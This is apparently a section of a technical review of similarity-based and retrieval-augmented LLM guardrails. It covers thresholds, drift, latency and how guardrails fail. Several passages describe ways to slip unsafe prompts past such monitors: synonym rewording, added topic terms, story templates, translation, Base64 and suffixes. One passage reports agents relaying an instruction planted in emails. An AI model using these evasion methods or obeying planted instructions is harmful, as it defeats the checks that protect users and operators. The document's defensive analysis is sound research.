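Suppose an operator tests a similarity guardrail on 10,000 prompts, 100 of them unsafe, and gets these results at two thresholds. The numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Unsafe prompts caught | Unsafe prompts missed | Safe prompts blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60% | 1% | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |
| 0.70 | 85% | 6% | 85 | 15 | 594 | 13% |

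Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces the number of missed unsafe prompts from 40 to 15 but increases the number of blocked safe prompts from 99 to 594. That is 495 more safe prompts blocked for 25 more unsafe ones caught, or 19.8 for each. The lower threshold is therefore better only if missing an unsafe prompt is more than 19.8 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

That figure depends on how common unsafe prompts are. If only 10 of the 10,000 prompts were unsafe and both rates stayed the same, the lower threshold would catch 2.5 more unsafe prompts on average and block about 500 more safe ones. It would then be worth using only if missing an unsafe prompt were more than about 200 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Choosing the threshold on a test set that is half unsafe would therefore give a much lower threshold than real traffic justifies.

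A miss also matters less if the answering model would have refused the prompt anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sampled replies from Google's Gemma 4 to 647 harmful requests. Four guard models scored the same requests, with thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. When the requests used indirect wording, the guard models' catch rate was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for requests Gemma refused as for those it answered. In the invented example, if the answering model would refuse 15 of the 25 extra prompts, only 10 count, and a miss has to be about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. It is worth running the labelled unsafe prompts through the answering model before settling on a threshold.

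Standard rules for picking a threshold have a cost ratio built in, whether or not the operator notices. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on guardrail classifiers, uses the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the largest difference between recall and false alarm rate. That is 0.70 in the example, with 0.79 against 0.59. The rule treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm here, because there are 99 safe prompts for every unsafe one. F1 picks 0.80 instead, with 0.46 against 0.22. *AlignTree* (2025), a jailbreak defence, uses a more general version of F1:

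Fβ = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

A β above 1 gives recall more weight. With β = 2 the example still favours 0.80, by 0.54 to 0.39.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* also reports a threshold set at the lowest score of any known harmful text. This threshold catches all the known texts, but one oddly worded example can lower it a lot. If P1 had the lowest score, the threshold would be 0.62, and P2 would be blocked along with many other questions about bank codes.

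### Checking on new prompts

A threshold nearly always looks better on the prompts the operator used to choose it than on new ones. Aurelio's *Threshold Optimization*, a manual page for software that sorts user messages by topic, starts with a threshold of 0.5 for each of four topics and gets 35% accuracy on 66 example messages. The software then searches for better thresholds, chooses values between 0.05 and 0.32, and gets 89% accuracy on the same 66 messages. Most of that gain is probably real, since 0.5 was far too high for the encoder, but the 89% is likely to be optimistic. Seven of the messages fit none of the topics, and these stop the thresholds from falling to zero.

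Xiao tested a DonkeyRail threshold on new data. The threshold had raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies, but on 192 legitimate replies to differently worded requests it raised 15 false alarms with one language model and 69 with another. For the first model, it also caught only 1 of the 19 replies that passed on a malicious instruction, down from 11 at the default threshold. DonkeyRail measures word overlap, not embedding similarity, but Frias found a similar drop with a rule that combined the cosine similarity of embeddings with word overlap. Frias fitted the rule on one set of texts and tested it, unchanged, on two others. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 0.750 on the project's own test texts and 0.533 on texts from a separate writing session, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

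In both studies the new texts followed a different pattern, and a random split of one dataset wouldn't have revealed the problem. A live service can come closest to this test by setting the threshold on one month's prompts and checking it on the next month's. If the operator adjusts the threshold after seeing the second month's results, they need a third month's prompts to check it.

### Checking again after a change

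A change of encoder calls for a new threshold, and so does a change to the library, since added texts change the scores.

Resetting the threshold after changing the stored examples doesn't always restore the old behaviour. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored unsafe prompts with SAA-style ones and reset the threshold to 5% false alarms. With Llama 3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven kinds of jailbreak fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, average recall on the other eleven fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and recall on SAA fell too. The side effects may be smaller with plain similarity scoring, which is simpler than MTK's, but anyone who adds examples of one attack should recheck recall on the others.

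Encoders can also change without the operator doing anything, for example when a provider updates a hosted model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a change by adding random noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier used. The classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The paper describes the shift as about 1 degree, but by its formula, noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself, so the shift is closer to 30 degrees. The experiment shows that a classifier can fail completely and still report high confidence, so watching the scores alone isn't enough, but it is weak evidence of how much a real update would hurt.

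A simple way to detect encoder changes is to keep a few hundred labelled prompts with their embeddings and re-encode them every day. If the cosine between a prompt's new and stored embeddings drops noticeably below 1, the encoder has changed, and the library needs re-embedding before the threshold can be reset. Changes in what users ask are harder to detect. The share of blocked prompts is a useful signal (1.59% at the 0.80 threshold in the example), but a rise could come from an attack or a new kind of harmless question, and distinguishing the two requires labelling a fresh sample.

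### Reflex-Guard and the threshold of 0.03

Reflex-Guard, a classifier from Ahmed's group that is trained on embeddings, is an example of how much a result can depend on the threshold. Before embedding a prompt, it decodes any text in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. One of seven classifiers then turns the embedding into a harm probability, and Reflex-Guard blocks the prompt if that probability is at least 0.25.

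Ahmed and colleagues trained the classifiers on 13,000 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies, and 13,000 safe prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. They describe a test set of 2,000 more AlpacaEval prompts and 2,568 harmful prompts from three other collections, one of them in Bengali. All the safe prompts came from AlpacaEval, so the classifiers may have partly learned to recognise its style.

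The best classifier, HistGradientBoosting, combines many small decision trees and had a recall of 95.9% and a precision of 95.2%. The headline time of 37.6 milliseconds is for another classifier, LightGBM, which had a recall of 95.8%. That time includes 35.3 milliseconds for encoding and 2.3 for classifying on a Tesla T4 graphics processor. Timed from start to finish, LightGBM averaged 54.9 milliseconds and HistGradientBoosting 69.8. The slowest 1% of prompts took at least 285 milliseconds with LightGBM and 464 with HistGradientBoosting.

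Ahmed's group compare these times with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2 and 723 for SafeDecoding, a method that changes how the answering model writes its reply. Both figures come from earlier publications, not from tests on the same hardware. The rival methods' recall figures also come from earlier publications, so the paper's efficiency score, recall divided by the logarithm of the time, compares results from different tests. An encoder with 33 million parameters is surely faster than a guard model with billions, but how much faster is uncertain.

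At the default threshold, HistGradientBoosting caught all 60 prompts with GCG suffixes (strings of odd characters that push a model to comply) and all 100 Base64 prompts, though only 7% of the latter without the decoding step. It caught none of the 60 disguised DrAttack prompts. Lowering the threshold changed that abruptly:

| Threshold | Share of DrAttack prompts caught |
|---|---|
| 0.03 or lower | 100% |
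| 0.04 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 58% |
| 0.06 | 33% |
| 0.07 or higher | 0% |

Ahmed's group reports that the 0.03 threshold blocked none of the 2,000 safe prompts, because the highest score among them was 0.027. This contradicts the precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25, which implies about 120 blocked safe prompts if the test set was the one they describe. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 could not reduce that number. The DrAttack scores are also inconsistent. Most reportedly lie between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would have missed them.

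The false alarm rate of a 0.03 threshold among real users is therefore unknown. Even if it raised no false alarms on AlpacaEval, those prompts are tidy instructions like Dolly's, and Tehabsim's results give good reason to expect more false alarms from real users. Ahmed's group suggest using 0.03 only for prompts with phrases typical of DrAttack, such as "for educational purposes". This spares most users the strictest setting but still applies it to students and researchers who write such phrases honestly, and the group report no separate false alarm rate for them.

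### The settings that retrieval needs

In a retrieval-augmented guardrail, the similarity score does not directly determine whether a prompt is blocked, so a poorly chosen similarity cut-off does less harm. The operator still has to choose how many retrieved texts to show the guard model, how similar to the prompt they must be, and at what guard model score to block a prompt.

The number of texts is the easiest to settle, since Class-RAG gained little beyond six.

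Retrieving a fixed number of texts can let in irrelevant ones, which a minimum similarity keeps out. *A Multilingual AI-Driven Conversational System for Cervical Cancer Awareness and Risk Assessment* (Olorunfemi, Rashid and Khashayar, 2026) describes a chatbot with a library of 14 short passages about the disease. For each question, the chatbot retrieves the four nearest passages and discards any with a cosine distance above 0.70, which is a cosine similarity below 0.30. If none remain, the language model is instructed to say that it has no verified information on the topic. The equivalent in a guardrail would be to have the guard model judge the prompt without examples. With this cutoff and the invented scores used earlier, a gardening prompt with similarities of 0.12 and 0.05 to the texts about bank codes would go to the guard model alone, while P1 and P2 would go with both texts.

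*Causal Memory Policy* (2026), a paper on what AI systems should retrieve from memory, uses the same minimum of 0.30 with the same encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. That minimum would discard almost nothing with some other encoders. One that Kim's group tested gave random pairs of prompts an average similarity of 0.721. A minimum that is too high discards relevant documents. In *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), a security paper that tested minimums on a search benchmark, raising the minimum cut one encoder's recall from 0.54 to nearly zero.

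Language can shift the scores too. The chatbot matches questions in Yoruba and Swahili against English passages, using an encoder trained mainly on English. Relevant passages may well score lower for those users, and a single cut-off would then discard them more often.

*Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) describes a way to find a starting threshold for any encoder. The method computes the distance between every two texts in the library, then tests the mean distance and the values one standard deviation above and below it as cut-offs. For a guardrail, the test would measure how well the guard model judges labelled prompts at each cut-off.

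The last setting is a threshold on the guard model's own output. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a guardrail platform, compares the raw scores z that the guard model gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe" as the first word of its answer:

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

For example, softmax converts raw scores of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe" into an unsafe score of 0.82. This looks more like a probability than a cosine similarity does, but it may be just as misleading. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate guard models it tested, had less reliable confidence scores. If a guard model gives a harmless prompt a score of 0.97, it will still flag the prompt after the threshold is raised from 0.5 to 0.9.

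A threshold can be nearly useless when a guard model reasons before giving its verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested guard models that read both text and images. It found that 99.8% of one reasoning model's scores were at zero or one, which left almost no scores in between for a threshold to separate. With false alarms held to 1%, that model kept only about a tenth of its recall. The scores of a model that gave only a label were within 4.3 percentage points of its actual accuracy on average. Class-RAG gives its verdict first, which saves time and may also make its threshold easier to adjust.

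The guard model's threshold should be set last, using the same labelled prompts and cost calculation as for a similarity guardrail. The model's scores depend on the examples it reads, so changing the encoder, the library, the number of texts or the minimum closeness can shift all the scores.

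## Paraphrased and disguised prompts

People can disguise an unsafe request by changing how it looks while keeping its purpose. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists several advantages of embedding similarity, including that it catches paraphrased attacks, works across languages and misses few variations of known jailbreaks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) says that similarity search cannot catch an attack whose meaning is new to the library of stored texts. These claims can both be true because some disguises barely change a request's embedding and others change it a lot.

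Disguising a prompt changes its embedding, and the effect depends on how the system uses its library. A guardrail that compares prompts with unsafe texts blocks high similarity scores, so any disguise that lowers the score helps the attacker. A filter that compares prompts with a list of approved topics refuses low scores, so the attacker has to raise the score. In a retrieval-augmented guardrail, the disguise changes which examples the guard model receives, but the model still reads the prompt itself.

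### Plain paraphrase

Replacing words with synonyms usually changes a prompt's embedding only slightly, but reframing the whole request, as the grandson's message (P1) does with U, changes it more.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well synonym swaps alone can get jailbreak prompts past a guardrail. The guardrail first compares a prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts and blocks close matches. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then compares the remaining prompts with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreak techniques. For the test, another model swapped synonyms in each of 1,440 jailbreak prompts for up to 20 rounds, stopping when the similarity score fell below the threshold.

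Only 232 prompts (16.1%) scored below it. The language model caught 184 of those, and 20 of the 48 that passed both checks drew a harmful reply from the answering model. The rewording made the attacks weaker overall. The share of prompts that passed both checks fell from 6.9% to 3.3%, and the share that drew a harmful reply fell from 4.9% to 1.4%. Chang's group suggest that edits that make a prompt less similar to known jailbreaks also damage whatever makes a jailbreak work.

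About 99 prompts (the earlier 6.9%) were already below the threshold before rewording, so the rewording probably accounts for no more than 133 of the 232. The rewording also never used the language model's verdict as feedback, so the 3.3% is weak evidence about an attacker who works against both checks. PAIR rewords a request until the answering model complies. Even with a further check on the model's replies, GuardrailAgent detected only 70% to 77% of PAIR prompts, depending on the answering model, but it detected every prompt from several attacks with fixed templates.

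Guard models, too, can change their verdicts when only the wording changes. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured this on chatbot replies, so its results are only indirect evidence about user prompts. A small language model wrote several paraphrases of each reply, and the study kept those that the same model judged equivalent. Each guard model then scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the threshold between verdicts.

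The table shows the percentage of replies for which at least one paraphrase received the opposite verdict. The first three columns group the replies by the score of the original version. The last two show the average of the three groups before and after training against this weakness.

| Guard model | Original scored 0 to 0.25 | Between | Original scored 0.75 to 1 | Average before training | Average after training |
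|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.3 | 44.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.8 | 50.9 | 18.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.1 | 27.9 | 9.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.8 | 28.4 | 15.2 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.6 | 29.8 | 15.7 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.5 | 35.0 | 6.5 |

Confident "safe" verdicts hardly ever changed, but confident "unsafe" verdicts, the ones an attacker wants to change, changed for between a third and three quarters of the replies. Round figures such as 75.0% and 60.0% suggest that the "unsafe" group contained few replies, yet the averages give it the same weight as the much more stable "safe" group. Some of the changes were probably corrections, since the groups are based on the guard model's score, not on whether the reply was harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a guard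 model scored a polite refusal 0.41, which counts as unsafe, and a differently worded refusal 0.98.

Pinneri and Louizos gave all versions of a reply the same target score and fine-tuned the guard model towards it. When they used the average score as the target, the guard models drifted towards classifying everything as safe, which made them consistent but less accurate. Their own rule sets the target lower when a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest. With this rule, accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five of the six guard models and fell by 0.1 points for the other.

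The gains carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles such as legal language and pirate talk. For the larger Llama Guard, the share of confident "unsafe" verdicts that changed fell from 58.3% to 37.0%, but the share of confident "safe" verdicts that changed rose from 6.5% to 10.0%. For the larger Granite Guardian, the first share fell from 20.0% to 16.7% and the second rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

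### Topic words as camouflage

A user can also leave the request unchanged and add words from a subject that the guardrail accepts. The added words move the embedding towards that subject, which lowers its similarity score against a library of unsafe texts and raises its score against a list of approved topics.

The export-control test by Rzepka and colleagues is an example of the second case. They set the centroid filter's threshold to classify as many as possible of 86 on-topic and 86 off-topic questions correctly, and trained the support vector machine on the same 172 questions. They chose the added terms, one to five per question, at random from 6,582 they had extracted from a 360-page booklet on trade controls.

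This table shows the percentage of 336 off-topic questions that each filter refused:

| Encoder | Centroid, 1 term | 3 terms | 5 terms | Trained classifier, 1 term | 3 terms | 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 78 | 39 | 20 | 89 | 74 | 57 |
| Japanese BERT | 71 | 58 | 58 | 96 | 84 | 64 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 55 | 17 | 9 | 98 | 83 | 68 |
| BGE-M3 | 71 | 45 | 29 | 97 | 85 | 70 |
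| BGE multilingual Gemma 2 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 82 | 51 |

With E5-large, the centroid rule refused only 55% of the questions even with one added term. With the Gemma 2 encoder, it refused nearly all of them regardless of the number of added terms. Results were similar on a second test set of 34 questions, where the Gemma 2 centroid rule refused every question at every number of added terms and the classifier refused 59% with five. The study has no results for questions without added terms, so the effect of the first term is unknown.

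Rzepka's group explain the Gemma 2 result by calling the centroid a purity filter. On their account, genuine questions form a tight cluster, and any added text, even on-topic terms, dilutes a question and moves it away from the centre. This remains a conjecture, because they don't report how the similarities changed, and with the other four encoders, added terms mostly got more questions through the same rule.

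The study measured only refusals of off-topic questions, so a filter that refused every question would get a perfect score. The Gemma 2 filter can't have been quite that strict when its threshold was set, because refusing all 172 questions would have been right only half the time. But the on-topic questions in that set were the same ones that made up the average, and the study tested no new ones. If the purity explanation is right, the filter might also refuse a genuine question from an exporter who names several controlled items, because it would look rather like a disguised one. Adding the same terms to genuine questions would test this.

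A retrieval-augmented guardrail would probably fetch the wrong texts for these questions, ones about export rules. The guard model would still detect that the user is asking about something else, because the added terms leave the question intact. Rzepka's group didn't test this. The Wikipedia experiment by She and colleagues gives some reason for caution, because harmless text in the guard model's input changed about a tenth of the verdicts on harmful queries.

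### Stories and templates

Many jailbreaks wrap a request in a story, a role or a task, and the wrapper is often much longer than the request. A rough model shows what this does to the score. Suppose the embedding of the whole prompt is a weighted average of the request's embedding r and the wrapper's embedding w, rescaled to length 1, and that the wrapper supplies 80% of the tokens:

q = (0.2r + 0.8w) / ‖0.2r + 0.8w‖

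This is an approximation, because real encoders let the words in a text affect one another. If the request and the wrapper have a similarity of 0.2, the squared length in the denominator is 0.04 + 0.64 + 0.064 = 0.744, and the length is 0.86. Even if the library holds an exact copy of the plain request, the wrapped prompt's similarity to it is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.86 = 0.42, which is far below the default thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 discussed earlier.

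Now suppose the library holds the same wrapper around a different request, and the two requests have a similarity of 0.1. The two wrapped prompts have a similarity of 0.95. This explains why a few stored examples are enough to cover a new template. It also explains the false alarms, because a harmless request in that wrapper would score about 0.95 too.

For the difference rule, also storing the wrapper around a safe request doesn't help much. If U and S are equally similar to the wrapper and both are stored inside it, the wrapper's contribution cancels, leaving only that of the requests, multiplied by 0.04 / 0.744, or about 0.05. P1's difference of +0.07 would shrink to about +0.004, too small to separate from noise. Scoring the prompt in pieces avoids this if the request is in a piece of its own. The other obvious response is to lower the threshold, but how many false alarms this would cause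 is uncertain, as described for Reflex-Guard.

In a retrieval-augmented guardrail, the search would find examples with the same wrapper, and the guard model would have to work out what the user is asking for. RePD, a method from Wang, Liu and Xiao (2024), was an early attempt to teach that step to the answering model. It searches a database of known jailbreak templates for one that matches the user's prompt, then shows the model a worked example that separates that template into the wrapper and the harmful request. The model can then do the same with the user's prompt and respond to the request inside it. RePD uses similarity to find the template, which it does well, and leaves the model to judge the request. The method depends on the database containing the template or something close to it.

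Examples help little when they use a different template from the attack's. In a preliminary test by Chen and colleagues, examples of refusing ReNeLLM prompts, which use a different template from Skeleton Key, reduced Skeleton Key's average success rate only from 53.4% to 42.5%. Examples of refusing plainly worded requests worked about as well.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, try to get around the wording of the wrapper altogether. Their guardrail, EDDF, works like this:

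1. For each known jailbreak, a language model writes a summary of at most 150 characters that describes how the prompt hides or frames its request, such as a fictional role combined with an order to ignore ethical rules. The library stores the embeddings of these summaries.
2. When a prompt arrives, the language model writes the same kind of summary for it, and the search finds the five nearest stored summaries with a cosine similarity above 0.5.
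3. The language model reads the prompt, its summary and the matching jailbreaks, works out what the user really wants, and gives a verdict. If no stored summary is close enough, it judges the prompt without examples.

Xiang's group tested this on known jailbreaks that they had disguised again in eight ways, including nested stories, code-completion tasks, other languages and ciphers. The harmless prompts were XSTest's safe questions and ordinary instructions in similar disguises, so a disguise alone didn't show that a prompt was harmful. The answering model was Qwen-Plus.

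| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| EDDF | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| EDDF, but the nearest summary's similarity decides | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| EDDF with raw prompts in place of summaries | 21.6% | 22.1% |
| Detector based on embeddings of the prompts | 44.7% | 12.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.4% | 8.3% |
| Guard model with a few example attacks | 80.3% | 1.9% |

The second row is a similarity guardrail built on EDDF's library, and it did much worse on both measures. Each summary describes the disguise but leaves out what the user wants, so a harmless prompt in the same disguise gets nearly the same summary and score. EDDF's language model can tell harmful and harmless prompts apart because it also reads the prompt itself.

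The system in the third row is closer to an ordinary retrieval-augmented guardrail, since it searches with the raw prompts and lets a language model decide. More than a fifth of the attacks succeeded against it, and it blocked more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. Reading the prompt therefore doesn't fully protect a guard model from poorly chosen examples. The last row also suggests this, since the guard model with example attacks stopped fewer attacks than Llama Guard 3, though the two also differ in how much they block in general.

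EDDF's 5.7% is probably too optimistic. With three, seven or ten examples instead of five, between 9.1% and 9.6% of attacks succeeded and the guardrail blocked 7.6% to 10.2% of harmless prompts. With a minimum similarity of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.7, between 10.1% and 11.9% of attacks succeeded. Results were worse on both sides of the chosen settings, with no smooth trend, as one would expect if Xiang's group picked the best of several noisy results on the test prompts. The choice of language model matters more than either setting. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 25.9% of attacks succeeded and the guardrail blocked 17.2% of harmless prompts.

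Role-play is also common among honest users. GuardrailAgent blocked 16 of 1,000 harmless prompts, and Chang and colleagues print two of them. One user asked, in the role of a software engineer, for a simple coding exercise for interns. The nearest stored "jailbreak" was a prompt that sets up a coding mentor. The other asked for a one-day tour of Rome and matched a stored request for a travel itinerary. The stored texts came from a public collection of jailbreak prompts, but the excerpts that Chang and colleagues print look harmless. An operator who loads such a collection without reading it stores ordinary role-play as unsafe.

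A wrapper can also contain instructions aimed at the guard model. Chang's group added five kinds of such instructions to the end of their jailbreak prompts to try to make GuardrailAgent report that it was uncertain. Its detection rate before the model answered was 93.1% without the instructions and between 85.9% and 93.1% with them. They attribute the drop to the added text making the prompts less similar to the stored ones, and found no case where the instructions reliably controlled the verdict. They had put markers around the user's prompt to separate it from the guard model's instructions, an easy precaution to copy.

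### Translation

An encoder trained to align languages should give a prompt and its translation similar embeddings, because they have the same meaning. An encoder without that training may place the translation almost anywhere. With such an encoder, a guardrail that compares prompts with unsafe English texts misses the same requests in other languages, and a filter with a list of approved topics refuses questions in other languages even when they are on topic.

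Rzepka and colleagues translated 34 off-topic questions into English and sent them to their filters, which they had built from Japanese questions only. The table shows the percentage refused:

| Encoder | Centroid | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 79 | 97 |
| Japanese BERT | 100 | 100 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 100 | 97 |
| BGE-M3 | 82 | 97 |
| BGE multilingual Gemma 2 | 100 | 100 |

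Each question is worth about three percentage points, so 97% means that one question got through. Rzepka's group read the high figures as evidence that the better multilingual encoders carry meaning across languages. But the encoder trained only on Japanese also refused every question, presumably because any English text is far from the Japanese average, as Rzepka's group partly acknowledge. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that an encoder understood the questions. English questions about export rules would distinguish understanding from a failure to understand, but the test included none.

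The results also don't apply to a guardrail that blocks prompts similar to known unsafe texts. If the English and Japanese versions of a question have dissimilar embeddings, the export filter looks strong because it refuses the English one, but a guardrail with a library of unsafe Japanese texts would let the English version through. An operator can test for this by translating part of the library and comparing each text with its translation. If the similarities are below the threshold, the library needs entries in the users' languages or the software has to translate prompts before embedding them.

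Rzepka's group did not add Japanese export terms to the English questions because they assumed an attacker writing in English wouldn't know them. That assumption is weak, since any chatbot will translate a list of terms. The group plans to test English questions with the Japanese terms added.

Wrong examples may matter less in a retrieval design. That would explain why none of the Marathi requests from Chen and colleagues succeeded, even though the search was less accurate for them. The answering models could read Marathi and had refusals of some kind as examples.

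### Altered characters and codes

Typos, inserted spaces and look-alike letters break words into fragments that are rare in an encoder's training data. The embedding then carries less of the request's meaning, and its similarity to every normal text tends to fall. Base64 or a cipher disguises the request further, because the encoded text shares no words with the original. A guardrail that compares prompts with a library of unsafe texts lets these encoded prompts through unless the library holds similarly encoded ones, and even then a match may reflect the code more than the request.

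Undoing the change before embedding the prompt addresses this problem. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* combines its similarity script with prompt sanitisation, which cleans up the text, and a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Garbled text has high perplexity, but so do some harmless inputs, such as unusual names or code. Checking both the original and the decoded prompt is safer, since decoding can go wrong and the original may already be unsafe.

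Decoding works only for codes the operator expects. Reflex-Guard caught all the Base64 prompts in its test after decoding them, but an answering model may also understand a cipher the user explains in the prompt. A guard model has an advantage if it can read whatever the answering model can.

Guard models differ widely in that ability. In tests by Chang and colleagues, Meta's small classifier PromptGuard and OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the Base64 prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged all of them and GuardrailAgent flagged 98.1%. Llama Guard 4 may have decoded the requests, or it may treat encoded text as suspicious. The test can't distinguish these explanations because its harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and role-play, with no Base64. If Llama Guard 4 does treat encoded text as suspicious, it could wrongly flag a developer who pastes encoded data into a coding assistant.

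Small spelling changes are easier for a guard model to handle, and Class-RAG still did modestly better than the same kind of model without retrieval on prompts with altered characters. GCG suffixes leave the request readable. Chen and colleagues used a version of GCG that applies one suffix to many requests. Its average success rate fell from 34.9% to 2.5% when the answering models received retrieved refusals, and to 9.9% when they received fixed refusals. The library held only plainly worded requests, so the search seems to have found useful examples despite the suffix.

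### Resemblance and permission

Undoing a disguise shows what a text asks for, but the right verdict sometimes also depends on who is asking. Xiao studied this with AI agents that pass messages to one another, using DonkeyRail's measures of word overlap instead of embeddings. The numbers therefore don't apply to prompt screening, though part of the argument does.

Xiao placed an instruction among the old emails that an agent could read. It told the agent to do a small sum and pass the procedure on. The next two agents each received the previous agent's message and a new number. Xiao counted the instruction as passed on only if both did the sum with their new numbers, since copying an old answer would give the wrong result. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 messages met this criterion, and DonkeyRail missed 8 of those 19 at its default threshold. Rewording had lowered the overlap without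 disabling the instruction. One message from the agent scored 0.013, against a threshold of 0.5, and both later agents still did the sum.

DonkeyRail also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. In 68 of these, the user had asked the agent to quote an email or reuse a template. It flagged none of the 48 ordinary acknowledgements. A word-overlap score has to be high when someone asks for a copy, so no threshold on it can account for the copying being allowed.

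More generally, Xiao argues that two situations can contain exactly the same text and still call for different decisions. To illustrate this, Xiao made 64 pairs of cases in which an agent shares contact details. The request, the stored record and the reply were identical within each pair, but a separate policy allowed the sharing in one case and forbade it in the other. Any fixed rule that uses only the text must get one case in each pair wrong, or 64 of 128 in total. A rule that also uses the policy can get all 128 right.

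This limit applies to guard models as well as similarity scores. A trainer on a bank's fraud team might type U word for word to prepare a staff exercise, and neither design can tell from the text of U alone whether the user is the trainer or a fraudster. A guard model can at least use information about the user if the software supplies it, such as a line stating that the request comes from a logged-in member of the fraud team. The operator's own systems have to supply that line, because a user who wants U answered could also type it.

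## Response time, cost and using both in sequence

A guard model can weigh things that a similarity score leaves out, but the answering model normally waits while the guard model reads the prompt. The wait has these parts:

similarity guardrail: time = encode + search

retrieval-augmented guardrail: time = encode + search + read + write

"Read" is the time the guard model takes to process its instructions, the retrieved texts and the user's prompt, and "write" is the time it takes to produce its answer. Comparing a score with a threshold takes almost no time in either design.

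### Encoding and searching

A similarity guardrail spends nearly all its time running the encoder, which took 35 of the 37.6 ms that Ahmed and colleagues measured for Reflex-Guard. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) timed five open encoders on a CPU. Two compact ones took 16.6 ms per query and three larger ones took about 31 ms. Google's hosted encoder had a median of 231.6 ms, and the slowest 5% of queries took at least 575.5 ms, mostly because of network delay and server startup. A similarity guardrail that calls a hosted encoder can therefore be slower than a guard model on the operator's own hardware.

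A larger encoder also takes longer. In the export-control study, the encoder least affected by added trade terms derives from the language model Gemma 2 and is many times larger than Reflex-Guard's. kNNGuard, which runs a language model to get its activations, takes about 47 ms per prompt.

Searching a few thousand embeddings usually adds very little response time. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the whole retrieval step takes about 2 ms in a guardrail from Apple. But slow software can make the delay significant. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a classifier that compares prompts with stored texts by their word counts. One extra scan of those texts, to fetch examples that explain a verdict, added 29.3 ms.

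### Reading and writing

A language model reads its whole input in one pass but writes one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass. A one-token verdict therefore takes little longer than reading the input. A 100-token rationale needs about 100 more passes, which can't run in parallel because each depends on the previous token.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber, the ride-hailing company, also limits the time its guard model spends reading input. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token, and it answers with a single token. About 93% of the input is the same for every request, so the software processes that part once and reuses the result. Excluding network time, at 5 to 50 requests per second on one accelerator chip, the median time was 19 to 25 ms, and 90% of requests took no more than 57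 to 61 ms. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't reliably meet Uber's 100 ms limit because of network and serving delays.

Retrieval loses much of that saving. The retrieved examples change from prompt to prompt, so the software can reuse only the instructions that come before them. If an example with its label and explanation takes 100 tokens and the user's prompt takes 50, the guard model has to process 50 new tokens with no examples, 450 with four and 850 with eight. Each further example adds roughly the same amount of time, but the total time rises less steeply than the token count because part of every pass is fixed overhead.

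Retrieving extra passages adds proportionally more to the response time when the model writes less. *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (2025) found that retrieving more passages made replies slightly but measurably slower. Those replies took 9.5 seconds on average with one model and 12 with another, and most of that time was presumably spent writing. A guard model that outputs one token spends nearly all its time reading, so the same extra passages make up a much larger share of the wait.

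Requiring a minimum similarity for retrieved examples also reduces the text the model reads, because some prompts then get no examples. Guo and colleagues found examples for 14.4% of the prompts in ToxicChat with a minimum of 0.85, and for 78.6% with a minimum of 0.6.

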